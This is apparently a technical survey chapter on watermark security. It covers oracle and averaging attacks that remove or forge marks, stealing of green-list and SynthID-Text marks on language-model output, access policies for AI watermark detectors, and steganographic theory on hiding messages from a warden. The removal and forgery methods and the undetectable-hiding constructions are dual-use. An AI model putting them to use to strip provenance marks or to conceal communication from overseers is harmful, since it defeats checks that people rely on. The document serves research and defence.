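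### Slowing the attacker down

The second contest, BOWS-2, ran from July 2007 to April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. Its mark had defences against sensitivity attacks. *Broken Arrows* (Furon and Bas, 2008) describes how its designers randomised the shape of the region in which the detector reports a mark. An attacker who has mapped one stretch of an irregular boundary knows less about the rest. Westfeld got round these defences too, once the organisers lifted the limit of 30 queries a day for each internet address (Westfeld, 2009, *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2*).

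Another idea is to make the detector's answers partly random. Suppose the detector in the worked example answers at random when the score is between 4 and 6, with the chance of a yes rising steadily with the score. Changing one sample by 20 then shifts that chance by only one percentage point, so an attacker who tests one sample at a time needs thousands of queries for each chip.

A cleverer attacker randomly raises or lowers each of the 10,000 samples by 20 in every query, then checks for each sample whether raising it tended to go with a yes from the detector. With a fixed threshold, about 16,000 queries are enough to get 84% of the chips right, and subtracting that estimate removes the mark with less distortion than the mark itself caused. The randomised threshold raises the number of queries only to about 17,000.

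Coarse answers help somewhat more. If a detector returns its exact total, an attacker can change three samples by 1, 2 and 4 and read all three chips at once, since each of the eight possible combinations changes the total by a different amount. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit per query. But every attack in the BOWS contests worked with yes-or-no answers, so coarse answers only slow attackers down.

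The operator can also limit the number of queries per day. At 30 a day, 16,000 queries would take one person almost a year and a half, but someone with 100 accounts or internet addresses could finish in less than six days. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the operator can recognise the same person behind several accounts. It does little against someone who needs only a few dozen queries to deduce the method.

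### Trained detectors are easier to fool

The marks that AI companies now put into pictures may be easier to remove by querying the detector than the best marks of 2008. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compared the BOWS-2 mark with two marks that use neural networks, Videoseal and TrustMark. All three were embedded at the same strength in 200 photographs, with a false alarm rate of one in a million. The attacker could ask the detector 2,000 yes-or-no questions about each picture. To remove the mark from every picture, the attack had to distort the pictures far more when they carried the BOWS-2 mark, by nearly 15 decibels, or about 30 times the squared error.

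The gap was even wider when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Changes close to the smallest that a picture file can record removed the trained marks, leaving the picture at a quality of about 60 decibels. Removing the old mark required lowering the quality to about 40 decibels, even though the attacker also had its secret key. Gesny and Giboulot attribute the difference to blind spots that neural networks develop because they train on a limited number of examples.

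They also point out that these modern detectors have no separate key. If a company publishes such a detector, or somebody steals it, attackers know everything they need to erase or copy the mark. The company then has to train a new system, whereas with a text watermark it could choose a new key. It also has to keep using the old system to recognise pictures already in circulation.

The old mark did worse than Videoseal against attackers who had no access to the detector and were willing to damage the picture visibly. The comparison left out rotation and cropping. It also left out SynthID, so it cannot show how well Google's mark would resist the same attack. But it does show that how well a mark survives everyday edits, an area where trained marks have improved greatly, is a poor guide to how well it will resist attack once its detector is public.

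Removing a watermark from text takes even less effort. Suppose a 200-word passage has 130 green words from one fixed list, and the detector's threshold is 3.1 standard deviations. The green count has to drop by nine to escape detection. A student who swaps words blindly needs about 60 swaps on average, because some of the original words aren't green and half of the replacements are. With access to a detector, the student can find out which words are green and needs only nine swaps.

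### Who may check an AI mark

Google gives the public more access to watermark detection for pictures than Anthropic does for text. In November 2025 Google began letting anyone upload a picture to the Gemini app and ask whether it carries SynthID, and it added video the following month. Earlier that year it opened a separate portal that also covers text and audio, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. Google has released its text watermarking method as open source, but outsiders can't use it to test Gemini's answers without Google's key.

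Anthropic offers its text detector only in a "private preview". Regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some companies that have to check marks on their own Claude outputs. Anthropic says it plans to widen access. Its checker for signed metadata is free for anyone to use, and it doesn't help attackers forge a signature or delete the metadata.

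The EU's code of practice on marking makes a similar distinction. According to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), companies that sign the code must give users a tool for detecting AI content, generally for free. But only specialists get access to methods the code classes as less reliable, including watermark detection in ordinary text, and to forensic tools that look for AI content without a mark. By this account, the reason is the risk of wrong answers, but the restriction also keeps an oracle away from most people who would want to remove a text mark. The risk of an oracle remains for pictures and sound, where free public detectors are the rule.

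Restricting access to a detector puts the accused at a disadvantage. A university can apply to use Anthropic's detector, but the list of eligible groups does not include individual students. Someone accused because of a detected mark may be unable to repeat the test or find out whether a harmless use, such as proofreading, would have triggered it. A restricted detector also won't stay out of attackers' reach for long if thousands of schools and newsrooms have it, because one careless or dishonest user can give them access.

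The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to both public and secret detection tools. If the tools are public, EFF argues, people can keep editing a text or picture until the tool no longer detects the mark. If they are secret, every request has to go to the company that made the mark, and people might have to hand over private messages to check them. A social network that wanted to label AI content automatically would have to send every post to each of the big AI companies.

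The second objection is partly an engineering problem, since a large platform could license a company's detector and run it on the platform's own machines. But the platform would then hold another copy of the detector and, for text, its key. The first objection is harder to answer, but it matters less for people who never intended to remove a mark, and a public detector may help a newspaper reader recognise those people's pictures.

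### Keys that work only on some texts

*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a company to share detection without giving everyone the same powers. In its example of a scientific conference, authors should not have a detector, because they could use it to remove the watermark from AI-written papers. The senior reviewers for each subject need one, but have no reason to test papers in other subjects. An unrestricted detection key would also let its holder scan a person's public posts and learn which topics they ask AI about.

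In this system, a classifier assigns a topic to the model's answer. The company combines the topic with its master key to produce a key for that topic, then generates the answer again with a mark that depends on the topic key. It can give a reviewer a limited key that produces only the topic keys for, say, medicine. To the reviewer, marked texts on other topics look the same as unmarked ones. Issuing a separate key for every combination of attributes would be impractical, since 50 yes-or-no attributes allow 2^50 combinations. Instead, the reviewer's program calculates the topic keys it needs from one short limited key.

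The prototype is far from practical use. With a small language model, keys detected 86–98% of texts on their own topic, but also 14–33% of texts on other topics. Huang and colleagues attribute this overlap to the high false alarm rate of the code they used. Because of that rate, a university could not rely on such a detector to accuse anyone. Marking also slowed generation, from 5.6 to 10.5 seconds for a 400-token answer and from 5.8 to 16.4 seconds for a 600-token answer. The first 100 tokens of each answer carry no mark.

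Even a perfect version would only limit the damage. Huang and colleagues prove that a key for one topic does not help remove marks from texts on another, as long as the edits are small. A reviewer with a key for medicine could still use it to remove the marks from a medical paper, or pass the key to an author.

Other researchers want to give everyone the detection key. The idea dates to the late 1990s, when designers began proposing marks with a secret key for embedding and a public one for detection. Researchers later showed how to defeat some of those marks using only the public key. Newer schemes come with proofs. Huang and colleagues cite one that stays robust against attackers who can query an oracle, and cite *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* for a mark that can remain effective when the attacker has a public detection key.

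These proofs cover only some edits, and only a small share of edits to text. The public key doesn't help an attacker who makes few changes, but one willing to paraphrase the whole text can use it to check whether each draft still carries the mark.

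## Learning a mark from many marked works

An attacker without access to a detector can still learn a mark by collecting works that carry it. Different content obscures the mark in each work, but if the owner always uses the same key, all the works may contain the same pattern.

### Averaging the hosts away

Suppose the owner of the spread-spectrum mark from the worked example adds the same 10,000 chips, at an amplitude of 1, to every song. In any one song, the first sample reveals almost nothing about the first chip, because the host's standard deviation is 10. The attacker therefore averages the first samples of many songs, then the second samples, and so on. Each chip is the same in every song, so it stays at +1 or −1 in the average, while the unrelated hosts largely cancel. Averaging 10,000 songs reduces the standard deviation of the host noise to 10/√10,000, or 0.1. Each chip is then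 ten standard deviations from zero, so the attacker can read the whole pattern.

Removing the mark takes far fewer songs. Averaging 100 songs reduces the noise to 1, the same strength as the pattern, and the average then has the right sign for about 84% of the chips. Subtracting these estimated chips from a marked song, at the mark's amplitude, lowers its expected score from 10 to about 3.2, below the threshold of 5. An attacker who queries a detector instead needs about 16,000 answers to estimate the chips this accurately.

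Sound waves average out to zero, but pictures leave a pattern, since skies tend to be bright and at the top. An attacker can correct for this by also averaging many unmarked pictures and subtracting the result from the average of the marked ones.

A changing payload does not prevent the attack either. If the owner inverts the pattern in half of the songs, to send a 0 instead of a 1, the plain average comes to zero. But the collection still varies more along the pattern than in any other direction, and principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, can find that direction. In the worked example, 100 songs would give about as good an estimate as before. The attacker could not tell the pattern from its inverse, but could still erase the mark.

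Doerr and Dugelay, in *Danger of Low-Dimensional Watermarking Subspaces*, showed that this technique works well on video watermarks. Many methods make all the marks for one key by combining the same few patterns, whatever the video shows. The attacker also has many frames to work with, about 10,000 in seven minutes of film at 24 frames per second. Neighbouring frames look alike, so they cancel less well than unrelated songs, but a single film may be enough if every frame carries the same pattern.

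### How much each work reveals

Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking security part I*, built a theory around this weakness. They define robustness as a mark's ability to survive ordinary processing such as compression, even when someone uses it deliberately to damage the mark. *Security*, which they treat separately, means that unauthorised people cannot remove, read or write the hidden message, and the main threat to it is an attacker who works out the key. They assume that this attacker already knows the method, measure how much each marked work reveals about the key, and define a mark's *security level* as the number of works an attacker needs to estimate the key accurately.

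With spread-spectrum marks, each additional work reveals the same amount of information about the mark, and the squared error of the attacker's estimate is inversely proportional to the number of works. The security level is proportional to the ratio of the host's power to the mark's power. In the worked example that ratio is 100, so the level is about 100 works. If the mark's power is split among ten patterns so that it can carry a longer message, the level rises to about 1,000 works, provided the attacker knows the messages.

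A stronger mark is therefore easier to learn. Doubling the amplitude doubles the detection score, but the attacker then needs only a quarter as many works. This conflict between robustness and security may not hold for every mark or every measure of security. In *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, Bas and Furon measured security by the chance of guessing a key that works as well as the real one, and found no conflict in the two marks they examined.

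What else the attacker knows also matters. Cayre and colleagues give the example of a mark that replaces 64 bits, at secret positions in a string of 512, with the bits of a message:

- If the messages are random and the attacker sees only marked works, the works reveal nothing about the positions.
- If the attacker also knows the messages, each work rules out about half of the wrong positions for each bit, so about nine works are enough to learn the key.
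- If the attacker has the originals instead, six works reveal about 63 of the 64 positions, but not their order. The attacker can erase messages but cannot read or write them.

The first case depends on the works carrying different messages. If every work carries the same message, the 64 marked positions never change, while any other position has only about one chance in 500,000 of staying the same through 20 works. A mark that only identifies content as AI-made carries the same message every time, so its designer cannot rely on differing messages to protect it.

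The designers of the BOWS-2 mark tried to prevent this kind of learning by making the mark more diverse, as *Broken Arrows* describes. The version that Gesny and Giboulot tested has 50 secret patterns and uses whichever is closest to the picture. Later stages of the contest gave attackers many pictures marked with one key. Bas and Westfeld (2009) then published two ways to estimate the key, in *Two key estimation techniques for the broken arrows watermarking scheme*.

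### Buyers who compare their copies

Marks that trace leaks allow a different attack, because every buyer gets the same work with a different mark. Two buyers can subtract one copy from the other, which cancels the work completely and shows where their marks differ. They can then mix the copies into a version that matches neither of them and may point to an innocent buyer.

Dan Boneh and James Shaw studied this *collusion* in the 1990s. In their model, a work has many marked positions, each with two versions, 0 and 1. Colluders can find the positions where their copies differ and choose either version there. They cannot change a position where all their copies agree, because nothing distinguishes it from the rest of the work. The length of Boneh and Shaw's code grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders. In 2003, Gábor Tardos found a code whose length grows only with the square,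 and proved that no code can grow more slowly.

The symmetric version of Tardos's code works like this:

1. For each position, the owner secretly draws a probability, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each buyer a 1 with that probability.
2. When a pirated copy turns up, the owner compares it with every buyer's code. A match raises the buyer's score and a mismatch lowers it, and matches on rare bits count for more.
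3. The owner accuses the buyers whose scores exceed a threshold.

An innocent buyer's score averages zero, with random variation that grows with the square root of the code's length. The colluders' combined score grows in proportion to the length and is divided among them. Doubling the number of colluders halves each one's share, so the code must be four times as long for them to stand out equally well.

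*Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) gives the length of the original code as

*100·c²·ln(n/ε)*

where *c* is the number of colluders, *n* the number of buyers and *ε* the accepted chance of accusing an innocent buyer. With a million buyers, ten colluders and a chance of 1 in 1,000, that comes to about 207,000 bits. Without collusion, 20 bits would be enough to number every buyer. At the 20 bits per second that the record industry asked for in 1997, the code would take almost three hours of music.

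Later work by Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, showed that a code about a fifth as long is typically enough. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) reports that the best versions need a factor of about 2 instead of 100. In the same example, that would be roughly 4,100 bits, or three and a half minutes of music. Twenty colluders would still require almost 14 minutes, so collusion-proof tracing suits films better than songs.

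AI outputs are less exposed to this attack, because two customers seldom receive the same picture with different marks. The attack could matter if a company put customer numbers into its marks and several customers had the company's AI edit the same photograph.

### Learning the rules of a text mark

An AI company is in much the same position as the owner who puts one pattern into every song. It produces millions of marked outputs, and the attacker can choose the prompts. For text, the attacker counts words instead of averaging samples.

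Suppose a model uses one fixed green list, and the mark raises the share of green words from 50% to 65%. Green words then appear about 1.3 times as often as usual, and other words about 0.7 times as often. A word that normally makes up 1 in 10,000 words would appear about 130 times in a million words if it is green and about 70 times if it is not. These counts would typically vary by chance by only about 10 either way, so a million words, or 5,000 answers of 200 words each, would usually be enough to show whether the word is green.

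If the list depends on the preceding word, the attacker has to count pairs of words, and a given pair may come up only once in 100 million words. This protects rare pairs much better than common ones.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated the attack against several green-list marks. They collected 30,000 answers from marked versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices at the time. From these they estimated which words the mark favoured in which contexts, and had another model write new texts using those estimates. Over 80% of the new texts were of acceptable quality and triggered the detector for the most prominent mark, with the detector's false alarm rate set at 1 in 1,000. Using only about 10,000 answers gave nearly the same result.

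The same rules also made that mark easier to remove. A paraphrasing program alone removed it from at most 3% of long texts, but one using the estimated rules succeeded in 76–90% of cases. An ordinary robustness test would have missed this weakness because the mark seemed to withstand paraphrasing until the attacker had studied enough outputs.

Tying the pattern more closely to several preceding words makes it harder to learn but easier to remove. One variant, which combined the three preceding words, lowered the success rate for new texts to 54–77%. But the paraphrasing program alone removed that mark from 71–92% of long texts.

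SynthID-Text, Google's published text method, has so far been harder to imitate than the green list. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 marked texts for each combination of two small open models and three marks. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector accepted 36–48% of the imitations of a green-list mark and 4–13% of the imitations of SynthID-Text. Removal worked against all three marks. After a paraphrase guided by the mark's estimated rules, the detectors found at most 4% of the texts, compared with 3–27% after an ordinary paraphrase.

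SynthID-Text may be resistant partly because its pattern depends on the four preceding tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested green lists that depended on a single earlier token, and imitation became much less successful when that token was four places back. But the attack used only the last three tokens, so it left out the one that determined the green list. An attack that also used earlier tokens might do better, though it would need more text.

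This kind of attack can also work on distortion-free watermarks, which leave the average probabilities unchanged. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) extends it to one such method by estimating the secret key from the model's outputs.

In all these studies, the researchers marked open models themselves. Even the tests of SynthID-Text used small models rather than Gemini, and none of the studies estimated the key of a commercial product. In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues did not know of any text watermark in commercial use. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT now have them. An individual could easily afford to collect 10,000 or 30,000 answers, but it is unknown whether that many would be enough against the commercial marks.

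### Finding out whether a model has a mark

Detecting that a model marks its text is cheaper than learning the marking rules. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for three families of marks that need only ordinary access to the model. The researchers estimated the average cost at under $3 for green lists, $0.30 for marks that draw on a fixed list of random numbers, and $0.10 for marks that switch off when a sequence of words repeats. The tests identified the right family on a range of open models, and the researchers also ran experiments on SynthID-Text.

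The second family shows how a mark can be distortion-free and still reveal its presence. Its key is a long list of random numbers, and each answer starts at a random place in the list. The number of starting places therefore limits how many different answers a prompt can have. If there are 2,048, then 1,000 requests for the beginning of a story produce only about 790 different ones, while an unmarked model would produce 1,000.

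Gloaguen and colleagues also tried their tests on the commercial models GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and found no evidence of a mark. The models may still have had one, because the tests detect only the families of marks they were designed for. Checking whether a model marks its text matters less now that the large companies announce their text marks, but the tests can also help an attacker estimate a mark's settings.

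### Averages of AI pictures

The averaging attack works almost unchanged on some AI image marks. In *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024) tried it on ten research methods, using up to 5,000 pictures for each. It exposed five marks whose patterns depended little or not at all on the picture. The other five adapted to each picture, and their decoders still read more than 95% of the hidden bits correctly after the attack.

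Tree-Ring was one of the five that failed, even though its rings go into the starting noise. Averaging many marked pictures revealed a faint ripple that was much the same in all of them. After Yang and colleagues subtracted the ripple, detection fell from 100% to 14% at a false alarm rate of 1%, with little visible damage. Part of the mark therefore behaved like a separate layer, which marking the starting noise is supposed to avoid.

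Gaussian Shading also lost most of its message, but its average pattern was much stronger, and subtracting it left visible flaws. The attack works only if many pictures share a pattern, so the result presumably does not apply when the encryption produces a new pattern for every picture. The study did not include Google's SynthID-Image. Like several of the marks that resisted the attack, SynthID-Image comes from a trained network, but that alone does not show how much its outputs have in common.

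### More keys and longer tests

The obvious defense is to use more keys. If a company chooses among 100 keys at random, each marks only one work in 100, so the attacker needs at least 100 times as many works and doesn't know which ones share a key. Even a few keys help. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a picture marked by Tree-Ring outscored an unmarked one after the attack less than 20% of the time when the attacker's collection contained a single pattern, but more than 70% of the time when it mixed three. The protection is only partial, since Jovanović and colleagues could still imitate a text mark when the model used several keys.

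Changing the key every month does less to slow the attacker, who can sort the works by date, but it limits the damage because a key learned from May's outputs is useless against June's. To stop the attacker from learning any key, a company would have to retire each one before it had marked enough works to reveal it. If SynthID's keys could be learned from as few works as the key in the worked example, Google would have needed about a billion keys for the 100 billion images and videos it has marked.

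The detector usually does not know which key to use, so it has to test many, and each additional key raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose each test has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, with a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations. Testing 100 keys would then flag almost one unmarked text in ten. Bringing the overall rate back to 1 in 1,000 requires a rate of 1 in 100,000 for each test, which raises the threshold to about 4.3 standard deviations.

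For the green-list passage of 200 words with an average score of 4.2, that change lowers the detection rate from about 89% to 49%. The passage would need about 330 words to get back to 89%, or about 570 words with a million keys. The required length grows slowly as keys are added, but the amount of computing grows quickly, because a detector with a million keys has to run a million tests on every text.

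The time needed to check a picture for many possible marks depends on the method. If the marks are in the picture's starting noise, extra keys add little time, because the slow step is running the generator backwards, and the detector does that only once before comparing the result with each key. The trained marks that Gesny and Giboulot examined have no key, so each new pattern would require running another network on every picture.

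Designers can also make the pattern depend on the content, so that an attacker who collects many marked works finds less in common between them. For text, An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, use a neural network to choose the green list according to the meaning of the passage. They trained it so that the mark would survive a paraphrase but disappear when someone reversed the sentiment or inserted hate speech. In an earlier version, better protection against such edits came with weaker detection and less resistance to paraphrasing, and the new training improves that balance.

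This detector has to run the network on each text to reconstruct the list, which takes longer than looking up words with a key. Its false alarm rate is also harder to guarantee. A random list contains about half the words of any unmarked text. An and colleagues had to train the network to keep that share near 50%, and the share may drift on kinds of writing that the training did not cover.

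## Steganographic security: when a mark can be hidden from everyone without the key

Anyone who learns a mark by collecting outputs relies on a statistical difference between marked and unmarked works. If a mark caused no such difference, the collection would reveal nothing about it. Steganography researchers have studied for decades when such a mark is possible.

The standard example in steganography is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and will separate them at the first sign of a secret message. Encryption alone doesn't help, because the warden would notice a page of ciphertext. In watermarking, the AI company takes the place of the prisoners, and the warden is anyone without the key who studies its outputs. The company can announce that it uses a mark, as long as outsiders can't tell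 marked outputs from unmarked ones. Telling them apart would be the first step towards learning the pattern.

### Cachin's measure

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, the full version of a paper from 1998, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Let *P(x)* be the probability of an item *x* in ordinary content, and *Q(x)* its probability in content with something hidden in it. The *relative entropy* between the two, in bits, is

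*D = Σ P(x)·log₂(P(x)/Q(x))*

where the sum runs over all possible items. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the warden can do no better than guess. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure.

If the relative entropy is *e* bits, it limits every possible warden:

1. The warden sorts all possible items into "clean" and "suspicious". Processing data cannot increase relative entropy, so the relative entropy between the verdicts on ordinary content and those on content with a hidden message is at most *e*.
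2. A warden who allows no false alarms calls all ordinary content clean. Content with a hidden message gets the same verdict only when the warden misses it, which happens with some probability *β*.
3. The relative entropy between the verdicts is then log₂(1/*β*).
4. Since this is at most *e*, *β* is at least 2^(−*e*).

At 0.1 bits, a warden who allows no false alarms misses at least 93% of the hidden messages, whatever test or computer they use. Allowing false alarms on 1% of ordinary content would lower that minimum only to about 90%.

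But the relative entropies of independent items add up. A hundred items of this kind have a total of 10 bits, which lowers the bound to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. A mark with a relative entropy of only 0.001 bits per picture would reach the same total after 10,000 pictures. The bound alone doesn't show that a warden can reach it, so Cachin also uses a classical theorem, Stein's lemma. Under this lemma, a warden who knows both distributions and accepts a fixed false alarm rate can make the probability of a miss fall at this exponential rate as the number of items grows.

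The spread-spectrum mark from the earlier worked example has an amplitude of 1 and is spread over 10,000 samples with a standard deviation of 10. For someone who knows the chips, the relative entropy between marked and unmarked songs is 72 bits. For someone who doesn't, the chips look like extra noise that raises the variance from 100 to 101, and the relative entropy is only 0.36 bits. An outsider who allowed no false alarms would miss at least 78% of marked songs. Over 100 songs, however, the relative entropy adds up to 36 bits, even if the owner uses new chips for each song.

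In this simple model, an owner who knew the exact variance could lower the volume of each marked song by half a percent, which would bring the variance back to 100 and remove nearly all of the difference. Real music is much harder to describe than Gaussian noise, and Cachin warned that the theory is only as accurate as its model of real content. For example, an encrypted message is perfectly hidden among random bits, but a warden would not let prisoners exchange random bits.

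### The square root law

People who hide messages in real pictures or recordings do not know the exact statistics of their hosts. Andrew Ker of Oxford University found that this changes how much they can safely hide. His *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010) gives a short proof of the *square root law*, under which the length of a safe message grows only with the square root of the host's size.

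Suppose a picture has a million pixels, each 0 or 1, and an ordinary pixel is equally likely to be either. The hider misjudges this slightly, so the pixels that carry the message each have a 60% chance of being 1. The warden counts the 1s. An ordinary picture has about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500.

| Pixels that carry the message | Extra ones expected | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
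| 1,000 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 |

The number of extra ones grows in proportion to the message's length, while the chance variation grows with the square root of the number of pixels. If the message grows faster than that square root, counting the ones will eventually reveal it.

The other half of the proof uses Cachin's bound. If *m* of *n* pixels carry the message, the probability of a 1 shifts by an amount proportional to *m/n*. The relative entropy per pixel is roughly proportional to the square of that shift, so the total for *n* pixels is roughly proportional to *m²/n*. If *m* grows more slowly than the square root of *n*, the total approaches zero, and so does any detector's advantage over guessing. In the example, 1,000 message pixels give 0.03 bits, so a warden who allows no false alarms misses at least 98% of such pictures. With 10,000 message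 pixels, the total is 2.9 bits and that minimum falls to 14%.

A picture with four times as many pixels can therefore hide a message only twice as long. If the hider knew that ordinary pixels were 1 exactly half of the time, they could encrypt the message so that its bits were also 1 half of the time. Each of the million pixels could then carry a bit, and a picture four times as large could carry four million bits.

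Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the proof to hosts in which each element depends on the one before it. They thought it unlikely that anyone would build a perfectly secure system for complex hosts such as digital media, because neither side knows the source perfectly. Ker (2010), in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, showed that a similar law holds when the warden's knowledge is imperfect too. Ker also proved that the square root law holds only if the secret key grows at least in proportion to the message, because the warden can exploit having too few possible hiding places to consider.

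Experiments support the law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested three real hiding methods. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) repeated the test with newer hiding and detection methods, on 9,539 photographs from one camera and 10,000 from a standard collection. The law still held approximately, although the length of a safe message may grow slightly faster, in proportion to √*N*·log *N* for *N* pixels. Other theoretical models allow a constant rate, and *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes the difference mainly to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.

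The law suggests a problem for watermarks that software adds to finished pictures, as Google's SynthID-Image does. The detector has to find the mark in a single picture, so the company can't weaken the mark as the number of pictures grows. Unless the marked pictures match the statistics of unmarked ones exactly, evidence of the difference adds up with each picture, and an outsider with enough examples of both could in principle detect the mark.

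### Choosing among ordinary samples

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn showed in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002) how to hide a message when the hider can draw samples of ordinary content but has no formula for its statistics. They define secrecy by a test. A warden with realistic computing power looks at as many ordinary samples as they like, then submits messages to a machine that either hides them or ignores them and returns ordinary content. The system is secret if no such warden can tell which the machine is doing noticeably better than by guessing.

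To send one bit, the hider does the following:

1. Draw a possible next piece of the conversation, such as a sentence.
2. Put the sentence, the secret key and a counter into a pseudorandom function that returns 0 or 1.
3. If the result equals the message bit, send the sentence. Otherwise, draw a second sentence and send that one, whatever its result.

The recipient has the same key and counter, and uses them to recompute the bit from the sentence. The recomputed bit is wrong up to about three times in eight, so the hider adds error correction to the message.

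If the function were truly random, each sentence would be exactly as likely as in ordinary conversation. The real function is only pseudorandom, but a warden who noticed the difference could also break the function. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography exists if and only if *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

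The proof requires every possible piece of content to have a probability below one half, so that the hider always has alternatives to choose from. It also requires a perfect sampler, which can return to the same point in a conversation and independently draw another continuation. Hopper and colleagues considered this second requirement the weakest part of their constructions. A person asked to write the next sentence of an email twice will remember the first attempt, and a warden could exploit the resulting pattern.

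A steganographic system needs some knowledge of the source. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives perfectly secure methods for sources with limited memory, but proves that for some other sources, any system that sends messages at a constant rate would need an exponentially complex program.

### A host that comes with its probabilities

Software for marking photographs never had access to the distribution of photographs. A language model, however, computes the probability of every possible next token before it writes one. Its operator can also return to the same point in a text and sample again as often as they like, without earlier attempts affecting later ones. Anyone who runs a language model therefore has the perfect knowledge of the distribution that Filler and colleagues thought unlikely in 2009. This is the largest difference between marking AI text and marking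 songs or photographs that already exist.

It also removes Cachin's worry about poor models of real content. The prisoners' letters have to resemble human letters, whose statistics nobody knows, whereas a company's marked text only has to match unmarked text from the same model. For the same reason, an undetectable watermark does not make AI text look human. A program that recognises a model's characteristic phrases would work equally well with or without the mark.

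Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, used this knowledge to build a text mark that nobody without the key can feasibly detect, even by sending the model prompts chosen in the light of its earlier answers. The proof needs only one-way functions. The method treats the text as a string of bits, for each of which the model gives a probability *p* that it is 1:

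1. The program begins with ordinary random numbers, so the opening of the answer carries no mark.
2. It keeps track of how unlikely the text so far was. The measure is the *empirical entropy*, −log₂ of the probability that the model would write exactly this text. An answer that required 50 even choices has 50 bits.
3. Once the total passes a threshold, the text so far becomes a seed. From the key, the seed and the position, a pseudorandom function computes a number *u* between 0 and 1 for each later bit.
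4. The program writes a 1 if *u* is at most *p*, and a 0 otherwise.

The detector tries different stretches of the text as the seed, recomputes the numbers and checks whether the text fits them unusually well.

The wait in the first two steps keeps the random numbers from repeating. In Aaronson's method, the few preceding tokens determine the random numbers, so the same phrase always leads to the same choice. A seed that contains 128 bits of entropy will practically never recur, so each answer gets fresh numbers. Any particular seed has at most a 1 in 2^128 chance of occurring, and among a trillion answers, the chance that any two share a seed is about 1 in 700 trillion. But if a model's text has one bit of entropy per token, a 128-bit seed takes up 128 tokens, leaving only 72 tokens of a 200-token answer to carry the mark.

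The marked part also needs entropy. The detector scores each bit −ln *u* if it is 1 and −ln(1 − *u*) if it is 0. These scores average 1 in unmarked text, and in marked text each bit of entropy adds about 0.69 to the total. For a string of *ℓ* bits, the total in unmarked text has a standard deviation of about √*ℓ*, so a score five standard deviations above chance requires about 7.2·√*ℓ* bits of entropy, or about 720 bits in a string of 10,000.

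The formal guarantee requires much more. As *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) summarises it, a passage of length *ℓ* needs an entropy of at least

*(8/ln 2)·λ·√ℓ*

where *λ* is a security parameter that makes failures rarer as it grows. With *λ* set at only 10, the formula requires about 11,500 bits of entropy in a string of 10,000 bits, more than such a string normally contains. The guarantee would begin at about 13,300 bits, and only if every bit were an even choice. Longer texts can be more predictable, since a text four times as long needs only twice as much entropy in total.

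In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues noted that nobody had yet validated the scheme in experiments, and that slow generation might make it impractical. Their own tests for hidden marks depend on prompts that leave the model few choices. As a compromise for simpler marks, they therefore proposed switching the mark off whenever the preceding tokens are too predictable.

### Codes that look random

The mark by Christ and colleagues is fragile because changing one word of its seed makes the detector compute the wrong numbers for everything that depends on the seed. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) replaced the seed with a *pseudorandom code*. Its codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can recognise a codeword even after many of its bits have changed.

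One way to build such a code uses a secret list of small groups of positions. In a codeword, the bits in almost every group add up to an even number, compared with only about half of the groups in a random string. Suppose there are 1,000 independent groups of three positions, all even in the original codeword, and an editor flips 20% of the bits. Each group then has a 60.8% chance of being even, so about 608 should be even, almost seven standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance.

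Groups of three would be too easy to find, because a computer could search all of the roughly 700 billion in a string of 16,384 bits. Larger groups hide the code better but tolerate fewer errors. With eight positions per group, the same 20% error rate leaves a group even only 50.8% of the time, so 1,000 groups would no longer be enough to detect the mark. The security of these codes depends on the difficulty of *learning parity with noise*, which means finding a hidden rule of this kind when some of the data are wrong. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard but have not proved it. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) uses a version of the same assumption to prove that a broader family of marks also includes an undetectable one.

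To mark a text, the program lets the codeword influence the model's choices without changing the average probabilities. If the next bit of the text is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the program copies the next bit of the codeword. If the model gives 1 a probability of 80%, the program writes 1 whenever the codeword has a 1, and 60% of the time when the codeword has a 0. The average probability of a 1 is still 80%, and the text matches the codeword 70% of the time. At a probability of 99%, it would match only 51% of the time.

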